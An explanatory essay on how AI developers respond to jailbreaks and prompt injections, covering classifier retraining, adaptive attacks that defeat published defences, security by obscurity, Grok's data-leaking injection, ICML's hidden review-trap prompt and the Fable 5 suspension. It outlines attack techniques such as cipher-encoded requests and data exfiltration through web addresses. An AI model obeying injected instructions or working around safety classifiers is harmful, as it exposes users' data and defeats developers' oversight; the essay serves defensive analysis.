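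Learning of an attack does not by itself protect anyone. The quickest protection is a filter that detects the text of the reported prompt, but an attacker can get past it by rewording the prompt. In Shen and colleagues' tests, changing a tenth of the words made many old jailbreak prompts work again.

To block the technique, the developer needs many different prompts that use it. Staff or a language model can write these, varying the harmful goal, wording, language and format. The developer then retrains a safety classifier or the chatbot itself on these prompts and on harmless ones that look similar. Retraining a classifier is usually quicker, because it is a smaller model and the change doesn't affect how the chatbot itself answers. Retraining the chatbot takes more testing, but the protection remains if someone runs the chatbot without the classifier.

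The developer then checks how many harmless prompts the new version refuses. If the training has caused too many false refusals, as it did with the past-tense attack, the developer may have to return to the previous step. Finally, the developer deploys the repair to every version of the product that needs it.

| Step | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the attack | Nothing yet |
| Block the reported text | That prompt and close copies |
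| Collect variants | Nothing yet, but the variety determines how much the next step covers |
| Retrain the classifier or chatbot | The technique, as far as the variants represent it |
| Test on harmless prompts | Refusals of legitimate requests |
| Deploy | Attacks on the versions that receive the repair |

For a prompt injection, the developer can also change the ordinary code around the model, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak.

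### How much a classifier can learn from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could automate the middle steps. Attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release, so the researchers asked whether a developer could instead block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They used six published techniques, including writing a harmful request in cipher, leading up to it over several messages, and hiding it inside a programming task.

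A defence could learn from as little as one successful prompt per technique. A language model summarised how the prompt worked, then made 1,000 attempts per technique to write prompts in the same style with other harmful goals. The researchers used the resulting prompts, along with harmless ones from real users, to retrain Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that screened the input to three chatbots.

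Retraining the classifier on one example of each technique cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new prompts of the same kind and more than 15-fold on unseen variants. For the attack that used codes, the original examples used a simple letter-shifting cipher or numbers that stand for characters, and the variants used Morse code. A technique that had worked half the time would work about 0.2% of the time after a 240-fold cut and about 3% after a 15-fold cut.

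Without the generated variants, the retrained classifier still let through an average of 12% of attacks across the two test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it had the full set. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that matched the known attacks. Patterns based on one example cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but did considerably worse on the unseen variants, as one would expect of a repair that depends on wording.

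The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. However, the harmless prompts used in training and testing came from the same collection, so it might refuse more harmless prompts from other users. The researchers acknowledge that retraining probably helped partly by fitting the classifier to that collection.

The results also depend on some favourable assumptions. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise successful jailbreaks after the chatbot had answered. The developer must do this before it has any examples to learn from. They also generated the test attacks in advance, so no attacker adapted to the updated classifier. They warn that a fast repair may be inadequate if one harmful answer could cause serious damage.

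Developers also need a way to notice attacks that do not resemble earlier ones. The classifier in *JailbreaksOverTime* was continually retrained but still missed most unfamiliar machine-generated attacks.

### When the success rate falls and total harm rises

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. A repair lowers the success rate, but if the attack becomes public around the same time, many more people may try it. This table uses made-up numbers to illustrate the effect.

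| | No repair: 90% succeed | After repair: 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack known to 10 people, one attempt each | 9 successes | 0.1 successes |
| Attack known to 10,000 people, one attempt each | 9,000 successes | 100 successes |

If an attack spreads from 10 people to 10,000 and a repair cuts its success rate from 90% to 1%, the number of successes still rises from 9 to 100. The repair is well worth making, since without it there would be 9,000 successes. But to get back to 9, the developer would have to cut the success rate to 0.09%, a thousandfold reduction. A 240-fold cut like the one in Peng and colleagues' experiment would leave about 38 successes.

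People can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 69 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Successes also differ in how much harm they do. Nine successes by people who intend to build a weapon could do far more harm than a hundred by people curious whether the trick works.

Ordinary software provides some evidence on how the number of attacks changes. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used data from Symantec, an antivirus company. They started with malicious files known to exploit particular flaws, then searched download records from 11 million computers for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before anyone had publicly disclosed the flaw it exploited, attackers must have been using that flaw as a zero-day.

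The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold, and Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files each day.

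Some of that increase might come from attackers repackaging the same file to look new, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains all of it. Their method also missed some kinds of attack, including those that did not use an executable file, so it may have undercounted the early attacks. Attackers had already found all 18 flaws useful, but most disclosed flaws are never used in a recorded attack, so the typical increase must be much smaller.

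### How soon attackers use a disclosed flaw

More recent data suggest that attackers move faster after disclosure than they did a year ago. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 software flaws that the security company VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23.43% of the flaws, there was evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, compared with 28.93% in 2025.

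Other parts of the data look less alarming. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had grown sharply. For every 100 flaws published, VulnCheck added only 1.4 to its list of exploited ones. Those additions include old flaws that attackers had only just started using, so the ratio isn't quite the chance that a new flaw will be exploited, but it suggests that the chance is low.

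Another measure, the mean time to exploit a flaw, is more worrying. It was about minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attackers started on average about a week before there was a patch (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). It was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

The two sets of figures are compatible. VulnCheck counts from a flaw's publication and reports a median, while Mandiant, the Google-owned company behind *M-Trends*, counts from the patch and reports a mean. A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for many months before a patch can make the mean negative, even if most flaws are first exploited after the patch. The companies also track different sets of flaws, and both sell security services.

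Attackers sometimes seem to know about a flaw shortly before everyone else. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security company GreyNoise found that attacks on network products surged a median of 11 days before a flaw was disclosed. GreyNoise sells warnings about such surges, so it has an interest in showing they are useful. If GreyNoise is right, defenders in these cases learned from the disclosure about attacks that were already under way.

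A software patch can help attackers, since they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes tests on Firefox and Windows in which language models did this work in hours. Users therefore have less time to install a patch than they used to.

When a developer repairs a chatbot that runs on its own servers, users have nothing to install and attackers have no new code to compare with the old. Attackers can still notice that an old prompt has stopped working. If the developer deploys the repair before the attack becomes public, all the newcomers who try the attack will meet the repaired version. The number of newcomers is harder to estimate, because a count like Bilge and Dumitras's would need the developer's own logs, and a paraphrased jailbreak is harder to recognise than a malicious file.

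### Attackers who adjust to the repair

Some attackers will change a technique when it stops working. Researchers who study adversarial examples learned that tests against fixed attacks made their defences look much better than they were. Almost no new defences came with a test against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020.

The tests used to evaluate defences were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Most added no protection. The attackers had full knowledge of each defence, and its designers had claimed it could withstand such attackers.

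Designers had often reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. These attacks usually make small changes to an image to raise a numerical score, and some designers had also chosen an unsuitable score. If a high score does not mean that the model has made a mistake, the attack can fail even on a vulnerable model.

Other defences only made the search harder. One used a network in which tiny changes to the image caused large jumps in the output, so the usual attack had no useful information about which way to change the image. That stops attackers who depend on this information, but other search methods may work without it. Tramèr and colleagues found that their successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. No single attack worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because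 someone has to tailor them to each one.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the automated attacks, a program proposed text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result, and used the scores to produce better text. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work on each defence. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

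| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds text chosen to make the model resist known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
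| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input distracts a model from a hidden task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Static attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The successful attacks often made the malicious task look like a necessary part of the user's task. Repeating the user's request does little to stop that, and a classifier that blocked such text would also block many legitimate instructions.

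The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they do not show which defence is best. They also come from tests with a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, and when they attacked the classifiers, their program had access to the classifier's confidence score for each decision. A user of a commercial chatbot usually sees only whether it answered.

On a selected set of cases, the competition's participants succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. A case counted as a success if any participant managed it, so one person working alone would probably have done worse. The automated results still weaken the earlier claim that a person must tailor every attack, because the program did most of the adjusting, although researchers chose the method for each defence.

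### Who gets to move last

Peng and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Nasr and colleagues because the two experiments gave the last move to different sides. In *Rapid Response*, the defender updated the classifier after seeing an attack, and the attacker could not respond. The experiment shows that a developer can quickly make a known technique much less useful to people who copy it. *The Attacker Moves Second* let the attacker adjust to a finished defence, and it shows that a low success rate for copied attacks is weak evidence of what a determined attacker can do.

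In the experiments with the Go program KataGo, both sides could respond to each other, and the defender had not won after nine rounds of attack and defence. A chatbot's developer has some advantages that KataGo's defenders lacked, such as being able to ban accounts and limit how many attempts each customer makes. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works might also design attacks to get around it, and they recommend testing this.

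A repair can therefore be worthwhile even if it does not stop the best attackers. In another made-up example, 9,990 people paste a published jailbreak, ten others know how to adapt it, and everyone tries once. At a 90% success rate, 9,000 attempts succeed. If a repair cuts the rate to 0.1% for the people who paste but leaves it at 90% for the ten who adapt, about 19 attempts succeed, nine of them by the ten skilled people.

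Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though every classifier they tested failed against adaptive attacks. How much harm is prevented by blocking unsophisticated attackers depends on whether the people who copy attacks are also the ones who would do serious damage. Many of them might steal data from large numbers of users. A small group willing to spend weeks on a jailbreak matters more when the danger is someone building a weapon.

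### Grok's unrepaired data leak

A developer that learns of an attack does not always block it. Researchers at the security company Adversa reported the encrypted-instruction attack on Grok to its developer on 3 June 2026, according to РБК-Украина's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* (2026). The developer confirmed receipt but gave no date for a fix, even after reminders in August. The attack still worked on 19 August, eleven weeks after the report. It could reveal a user's name, approximate location, subscription level and everything the user had typed in the current conversation.

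Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported the attack to a wide audience the next day, while it still worked. In the earlier table's terms, more people could know about the attack while its success rate stayed the same. Adversa itself demonstrated the theft, so this does not show that criminals ever used the attack.

The theft depended on Grok opening a web address that contained the user's data, and a rule in the surrounding code could have prevented that. Ars Technica argues that language models cannot solve the root causes of prompt injection, which may be true but does not explain why this leak stayed open.

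A similar attack got Google's Gemini to give instructions for an incendiary weapon, but it could not steal data in the same way because the tool that ran Gemini's code could not directly access outside websites. By August, the attack on Gemini was succeeding much less often. Adversa could not tell whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model or done both, according to *Защиту Grok обошли с помощью зашифрованных инструкций* (2026). Google may not have been responding to this attack, since a general improvement could have the same effect. Microsoft had meanwhile patched a flaw in Copilot, according to Punto Informatico's *Grok svela dati personali con la generazione dei riassunti*.

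Grok's developer may have tried to fix the leak and failed, or may have given it low priority. It had dismissed similar reports before. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher who had privately reported several prompt-injection flaws, including ways to leak data. The researcher spent weeks answering the company's questions, but the company closed all the reports as "Informational", a label that bug-reporting programmes generally use for findings that need no repair. The researcher then published the flaws so that users would at least know about them.

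## What developers gain and lose by hiding their defences

A developer that builds a new safety classifier can publish how it works or keep the details private. Secrecy may slow attackers down, but it can also discourage people who would have reported flaws.

Swire's 2001 paper, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, examines when hiding a defence helps. It starts with the example of a pit in a path, covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but not someone who has already jumped clear of it or has read about it online. Hiding a defence therefore works best when people are attacking for the first time, when they learn little from each attack, and when they don't tell others what they learned. Swire reduces these conditions to how closely each attack resembles a first attack.

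Software rarely meets the conditions. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which are traps that freeze it permanently. Someone with a single copy would be taking a large risk, but someone with twelve copies can set off all eleven traps, still have a working copy, and then tell everyone else about the way in.

Some hidden defences stay hidden even after they have worked. A trespasser who sees a companion fall into a pit learns where it is, but can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning it is there, unless the owner publishes the pictures. During the First World War, British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. They worked hard to make the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government so they could keep reading German messages. Swire concludes that the security case for openness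 is much weaker for monitoring than for firewalls or packaged software.

### Unlimited attempts and account bans

A public chatbot that lets people try attacks as often as they like meets none of Swire's conditions. Attempts cost little, each reply shows whether the attack worked, and people post successful prompts on forums. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58.

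An unannounced change to a defence can help for a while. Network security experts told Swire that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed a script they did not understand, and if step 23 failed, they were stuck. Similarly, people who paste jailbreaks from a forum may not know why a prompt has stopped working, or how to repair it, after the developer quietly changes a classifier.

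Account bans make repeated attempts harder. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 20% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with one account then has about a 5% chance of succeeding before the ban. An attacker with a supply of new accounts still needs 100 attempts on average, just as without bans, but will use about 21 accounts. Getting that many is easier if each account requires only an email address than if it requires a payment card or proof of identity.

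If a developer bans an account immediately, the attacker learns which prompt to avoid next time. A developer that reads its logs and bans accounts a week later reveals less, because by then the attacker may have sent hundreds of prompts and can't tell which one led to the ban. But the delay also gives the attacker another week of attempts. For an attack that has to succeed only once, such as one that extracts instructions for a weapon, the harm from the delay could outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

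Bans do not stop attackers from practising on another company's chatbot or on an open-weight model, or from sharing what they find. Keeping the monitoring itself secret also means that it cannot deter attackers, because they don't know about it. Swire points out that attackers can see a high wall from far away and decide not to bother. A developer could announce that it monitors accounts but keep quiet about what it looks for.

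Swire also considers whether openness would lead to a better defence. If defenders have already fixed everything they can and a flaw remains, publicising it may only tell more people how to exploit it. Prompt injection is closer to this situation than most software flaws are, since nobody has a complete fix. Where repairs are possible, though, the value of openness depends on who looks for flaws and what they do with the ones they find.

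### Who looks for flaws in a closed system

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory to study the effects of secrecy. In its model, good searchers report a flaw so that the owner can fix it, and bad searchers exploit the flaw or sell it. Anyone can examine an open system without any burden. Examining a closed system imposes a burden k, which could represent weeks of reverse engineering or the risk of a lawsuit. The first searcher to find a flaw in a system receives a reward.

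If n people search the same system, the chance that person i wins is

p_i = w(s_i) / (w(s_1) + w(s_2) + … + w(s_n))

where s_i is that person's skill and w is a weight that rises with skill. If one searcher has a weight of 3 and the other a weight of 1, the more skilled one wins 75% of the time. Someone who searches alone always wins.

The simplest version has two searchers, one open system and one closed system. A searcher chooses the closed system only if the better odds there justify the cost, which means that

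V × (p_closed − p_open) > k

where V is the searcher's reward for winning. Suppose that k is 2 and that a win is worth 10 to a bad searcher but only 4 to a good one. The bad searcher will choose the closed system if it improves the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. The good searcher needs an improvement of more than 50 points. If the improvement is between 20 and 50 points, bad searchers choose the closed system and good searchers choose the open one.

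Closing the system keeps many people out, but those who still search it are more likely to be the ones with the most to gain from a flaw. Economists call this adverse selection. In the model, good and bad searchers have the same range of skill, so the sorting comes entirely from the entry cost and the difference in rewards.

Park and Park's main theorem covers many systems, each with its own value and cost, and an uncertain number of searchers whose rewards vary from person to person. It describes equilibria, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. With enough searchers, a good searcher is more likely to win any given open system than any given closed one, and the reverse is true for a bad searcher.

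### How far the theorem applies to chatbots

The theorem assumes that bad searchers expect higher rewards than good ones on average, and that they are overrepresented among the people with the very highest rewards, though they can still be a minority there. Park and Park support these assumptions with interviews in which hackers described the "life-changing money" they could earn by selling a flaw. The assumptions may be less true of chatbots, where many people write jailbreaks for fun and a researcher can build a career on a good one.

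Developers can also change the rewards and costs. Suppose the developer in the example above gives vetted researchers private access, which cuts their cost from 2 to 0.8. They will then choose the closed system if it improves their chance of winning by more than 20 points, which is the same threshold as for the bad searchers. Paying researchers more for reports would have a similar effect. So a developer could avoid some of the harm in the model without publishing its design.

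The number of searchers matters because a closed system may attract none, in which case no bad searcher wins it. The chance of this falls quickly as the average number of searchers rises, and is below 0.7% when the average is five. Park and Park calculated how many searchers would be enough when one open system and one closed system have equal value and a fifth of searchers are bad. The table shows their results when the most skilled searchers have twice the weight of the least skilled.

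| Average motivation of good searchers (bad searchers: 2) | Entry cost 0.5 | Entry cost 1 | Entry cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 16 | 24 |
| 1.9 | 31 | 54 | 222 |

These are cautious upper bounds, so fewer searchers may often be enough. The bounds rise steeply when good and bad searchers have similar motivation. With a cost of 2 and a wider range of skill, the largest is 4,303 searchers. The best-known chatbots probably have enough searchers in most of these cases, since Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts posting jailbreaks in about a year. A small firm's assistant for its own customers might have only two or three searchers, and its owner can learn little from the theorem.

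The theorem depends on entry to open systems being free for at least some good searchers, however few, such as people who come across flaws by accident. If examining an open system costs everyone even a little, then as the number of searchers grows, only people with very high rewards will find any system worth searching. Open and closed systems could then attract the same mix of good and bad searchers. Park and Park think a small cost would not reverse the result for realistic numbers of searchers, but they do not prove this.

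The model also leaves out what happens after someone finds a flaw. In ordinary software, a report from a good searcher can lead to a patch that removes the flaw. A chatbot may still have many other jailbreaks after one is patched, so it matters less who finds the first. A report also helps only if the developer acts on it, and Grok's developer closed several as "Informational" without acting on them. The theorem gives good reason to expect closed systems to attract the wrong searchers, but it does not show how much harm this causes, and Park and Park know of no data that would.

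### Learning about attackers

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the enemy knows the system, but it doesn't require the defender to know anything about the enemy. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) argues that this gives attackers an unnecessary advantage. Defenders should be able to study attackers and adjust to them, just as attackers can probe a system and adjust to it.

Pavlovic illustrates the idea with a game in which two players push against each other's borders with equal force. A defender who just keeps restoring a round fortress will eventually lose, because the attacker can surround it, see where it is weakest and push there. The defender can instead give up a little ground to draw the attacker into an area where the defender sees each move in advance. Security engineers do something similar with a honeypot, a decoy they leave open to watch whoever breaks in.

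An attacker outside a fortress needs only one gap, so the defender has to guard the whole wall. The odds shift towards the defender once the attacker is inside, because a single telltale sign is enough to identify the attacker. However, the attacker in Pavlovic's game takes every bait, and Pavlovic calls the model very crude. A real attacker who suspected a honeypot might behave harmlessly in it or feed the defender misleading information, so honeypots are one of the defences for which secrecy matters most.

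Pavlovic also questions the assumption that attackers will find every attack that exists. Modern cryptography relies on problems that would take too much computation to solve. An attack could instead be easy to run but very hard to think of. Pavlovic imagines a bank account that a thief could rob only by proving P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture in computer science. Most experts believe the conjecture, so a proof probably exists, and so does the attack. But nobody has found a proof, despite a $1 million prize.

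Pavlovic proposes measuring this kind of difficulty by how long the shortest program that can compute the attack from the system's design would take to run. No AI developer can yet claim that its safeguards are secure in this sense, since that would require every possible attack to be hard to derive. The difficulty also depends on what the searcher already knows. In *Claudini*, AI agents did much better when given all 33 published attack methods than when given one, so an attack that is hard to think of today may be easy after a few more publications.

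A more modest argument for obscurity is that it makes attacks somewhat harder when added to other defences. An encrypted film DVD, for example, has to carry its own key to be playable, so its protection depends on people not knowing where to look. Pavlovic notes that this stopped most people until programmers worked out the system and released software that copied the method. The encryption was so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could have found the key by brute force in 18 seconds. The discs had therefore relied mostly on obscurity, which Hall and colleagues warn against.

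### Hidden weights, classifiers and system prompts

A developer can hide several parts of an AI system, and researchers have long studied how much attackers gain from knowing each. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) divides an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features of an input that the system uses, the learning method, and the trained parameters, or weights. Someone who knows all of these can calculate the most effective change to an input. Defenders test against such an attacker to estimate the worst case.

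An attacker who doesn't have the target model's weights can build a substitute. The attacker collects data similar to the original training data, has the target label it, and trains a new model on those labels. The attacker then calculates an attack on the substitute and tries it on the target. This works if the attack transfers, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools the other. If it fails, the attacker can use the target's response as another example to improve the substitute.

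Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker starts with no knowledge. Anyone who attacks a malware detector knows what it is for, and so has a rough idea of its training data. Knowing which features the detector uses is also important, because if it monitors what a program does when it runs, adding code that never runs will make no difference.

Hiding a chatbot's weights blocks the most direct attacks, and attacks developed on another model do not always work in their place. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, attack strings optimised on another model almost never worked on GPT-4o, but rewording requests in the past tense, which requires no knowledge of the weights, often did. Techniques often transfer better than exact inputs. The adversarial program that learned to beat KataGo won few games against other Go programs, but people who understood its technique beat several of them.

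The effect of hiding a defence's design is harder to measure. Nasr and colleagues' automated attack on MELON, a defence against prompt injection, succeeded 76% of the time without full knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it. Secrecy would therefore have prevented about a fifth of the successful attacks. This result covers one defence and a well-resourced attacker, and secrecy might help more against someone with less time or skill.

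A classifier can also reveal information with each decision. Suppose it gives one prompt a score of 0.99 and another 0.95, and blocks both. An attacker who can see the scores learns that the second prompt is closer to getting through, which the two refusals alone would not show. Ordinary users rarely need the scores, so developers lose little by hiding them. Nasr and colleagues' program had access to such scores, which an outsider would usually lack.

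Attackers can learn something even from a plain refusal. FAR.AI could distinguish requests that a company's service blocked from requests that the model itself refused, and an attacker could use that difference to decide which layer to work on. A developer could give the same message in both cases, but customers with legitimate requests would then find it harder to understand why their requests failed.

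A system prompt, the set of hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot before each conversation, is difficult to keep secret because the chatbot has to use it all the time. Pavlovic describes a similar problem with ordinary programs. Encrypted data only have to stay unreadable, but a disguised program must also run properly, and researchers have proved that some programs cannot run properly without revealing their code. No such proof covers system prompts, but attackers have several kinds of techniques for extracting them. A company can reasonably keep its system prompt private as long as a leak would do no serious harm, so the prompt should not contain a password.

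### Random and changing defences

Attackers learn less from a defence that keeps changing. Swire imagines a landowner who moves hidden pits at random every night, so that yesterday's map is useless. Swire also suggests selling software in many slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy may fail on another. He compares this to sexual reproduction, which may help animals resist parasites by making their offspring different from one another.

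A chatbot's answers to the same prompt usually vary, but this randomness does not protect it for long if attackers can keep trying. If a defence randomly blocks a given attack 90% of the time, seven attempts give the attacker about an even chance of at least one success. With 22 attempts, the chance is about 90%.

Randomness is more useful for slowing down an attacker who is trying to improve a prompt. Suppose one version works 2% of the time and another works 4% of the time. After 100 attempts with each, the attacker would expect two successes and four, a difference that could easily be luck. The attacker would need about 1,000 attempts with each version to be reasonably sure which is better. The extra attempts give the developer many more chances to notice the attacker and ban the account.

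A developer could also switch unpredictably between several classifiers. It would have to train all of them and test each for false refusals, and attacks might transfer between them if they were trained on similar data. Changing the design does not always prevent this. The Go program that Tseng and colleagues built with a different type of neural network was, like KataGo, vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Changing defences can also confuse users, since the chatbot might answer a borderline but legitimate question one day and refuse it the next.

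### Arguments for secrecy about AI

Hall and colleagues compare common arguments against openness in AI with older arguments about software. Sunoo Park co-wrote both this paper and the game-theoretic one, so they are not independent support for openness.

One argument for secrecy is that companies will invest less in AI if they have to give away valuable algorithms and data. Hall and colleagues reply that software companies said much the same, and that growing openness about security does not seem to have crippled their industry. That answers the worry about the industry as a whole, but a particular company could still lose money if a rival copied its work. A company can therefore have good commercial reasons for secrecy even if secrecy does nothing for its users' safety.

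Another argument for secrecy is that more openness will make AI easier to misuse. Hall and colleagues point to encrypted messaging and Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, which criminals use but which also protect dissidents and journalists. They admit that the comparison is limited, and that the fear of AI threatening human existence has no equivalent in software security. The risk also depends on what the developer discloses. Publishing a model's weights gives attackers the model itself and lets them remove its safeguards, which is far more than they get from an explanation of which kinds of request a classifier blocks and how often it makes mistakes.

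Some information becomes less useful once people know it. Hall and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming for it. If a developer published its classifier and the exact threshold for blocking a prompt, attackers could privately revise a prompt until it passed, and the developer would see none of the failed attempts. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this problem in software security. But they also point out that outsiders can't check a system for bias unless they know what it optimises for.

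Cryptographers can publish a design without revealing users' data, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data. Publishing a safety classifier's training set could reveal private conversations and would give attackers a large collection of jailbreaks, some of which might still work on other companies' models.

Secrecy can deprive a developer of outside researchers' help. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service for many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws. By contrast, NIST's competitions to choose new cryptographic standards require entrants to publish their full designs, and experts try to break them before anyone relies on them.

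The history of anonymised data shows why working attacks matter. Experts had warned for years that removing names from a dataset might not protect the people in it. Organisations took the risk more seriously only after researchers had identified people in data that companies such as AOL and Netflix had already released and could not take back.

Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that open-source software is safer only if people study the code and developers fix flaws promptly. An AI developer that publishes its classifier's design but ignores reports of flaws could help attackers more than users.

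### The hidden instructions in ICML papers

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid a prompt injection in the PDF of every submitted paper to catch reviewers who broke a rule against using language models. Some of its reviewers had agreed to this rule, called Policy A. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the injection was an instruction for any language model that read the paper to include two particular phrases in its review. A person reading the PDF would not normally see the instruction.

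The organisers picked each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. This made false accusations very unlikely. If a human reviewer happened to use 20 phrases from the list, the chance that both of the paper's hidden phrases were among them would be about one in 76 million. Across roughly 80,000 such reviews, the chance of even one coincidence would be about one in a thousand.

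The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, relays ICML's figures that 506 reviewers were involved and that 51 of them had used a language model in more than half of their reviews. ICML deleted all the reviews by those 51 people and removed them as reviewers. Most papers submitted to the conference must have an author who reviews other papers. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had broken the rules as reviewers.

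The true number of violations was probably higher. ICML says the trap may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied its answer. A reviewer who rewrote the answer could have removed the phrases. The 1% also understates the violation rate among reviewers who had promised not to use language models, because the total includes reviews by people who had made no such promise.

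The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, yet it still caught hundreds of reviewers. They may not have heard about it, or may not have thought to check. Like Swire's hidden camera, the trap also recorded violations without alerting the person, so a reviewer could submit several AI-written reviews before learning that anything was wrong. Publicity may even have helped by discouraging some reviewers from using a chatbot at all, though the number caught doesn't measure this effect.

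The random phrases do not protect the trap the way a secret key protects a cipher. Even without knowing the phrases, a reviewer who knows the method can extract the text from the PDF, find the instructions and delete them. Choosing new phrases each year would keep false accusations rare but would not stop such a reviewer from avoiding the trap.

Other conferences can still reuse the method, and some are interested. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports on the practice beyond ICML. In the article, Shah, who led ICML's effort, calls hidden prompts "viable and feasible" and says researchers strongly supported the strategy. Another researcher, Atito, calls it a "poor mechanism" that may filter out some bad submissions without solving the larger problems of peer review.

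The trap is also hard to use where the rules allow some help from AI. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* reports that about 70% of survey respondents said they were likely to use a language model to polish reviews they had written themselves. The organisers noted that allowing this would prevent them from using certain detection tools to find violations.

With each reuse, more reviewers will know to look for hidden text. The trap also depends on chatbots following instructions hidden in a document, a weakness that developers are trying to fix. A later conference might catch fewer people because fewer reviewers broke the rules, because more of them removed the hidden text, or because their chatbots ignored it.

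## How severity ratings count an attack's obscurity

How urgently a developer should respond to a reported jailbreak depends partly on who else knows about it. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest models for almost three weeks. Anthropic then published a draft scale that rates jailbreaks on four factors, one of which is obscurity.

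### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme.

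Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

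The government learned of Amazon's report, and on the evening of 12 June Anthropic received an export-control order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

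Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to future models that materially advance capabilities.

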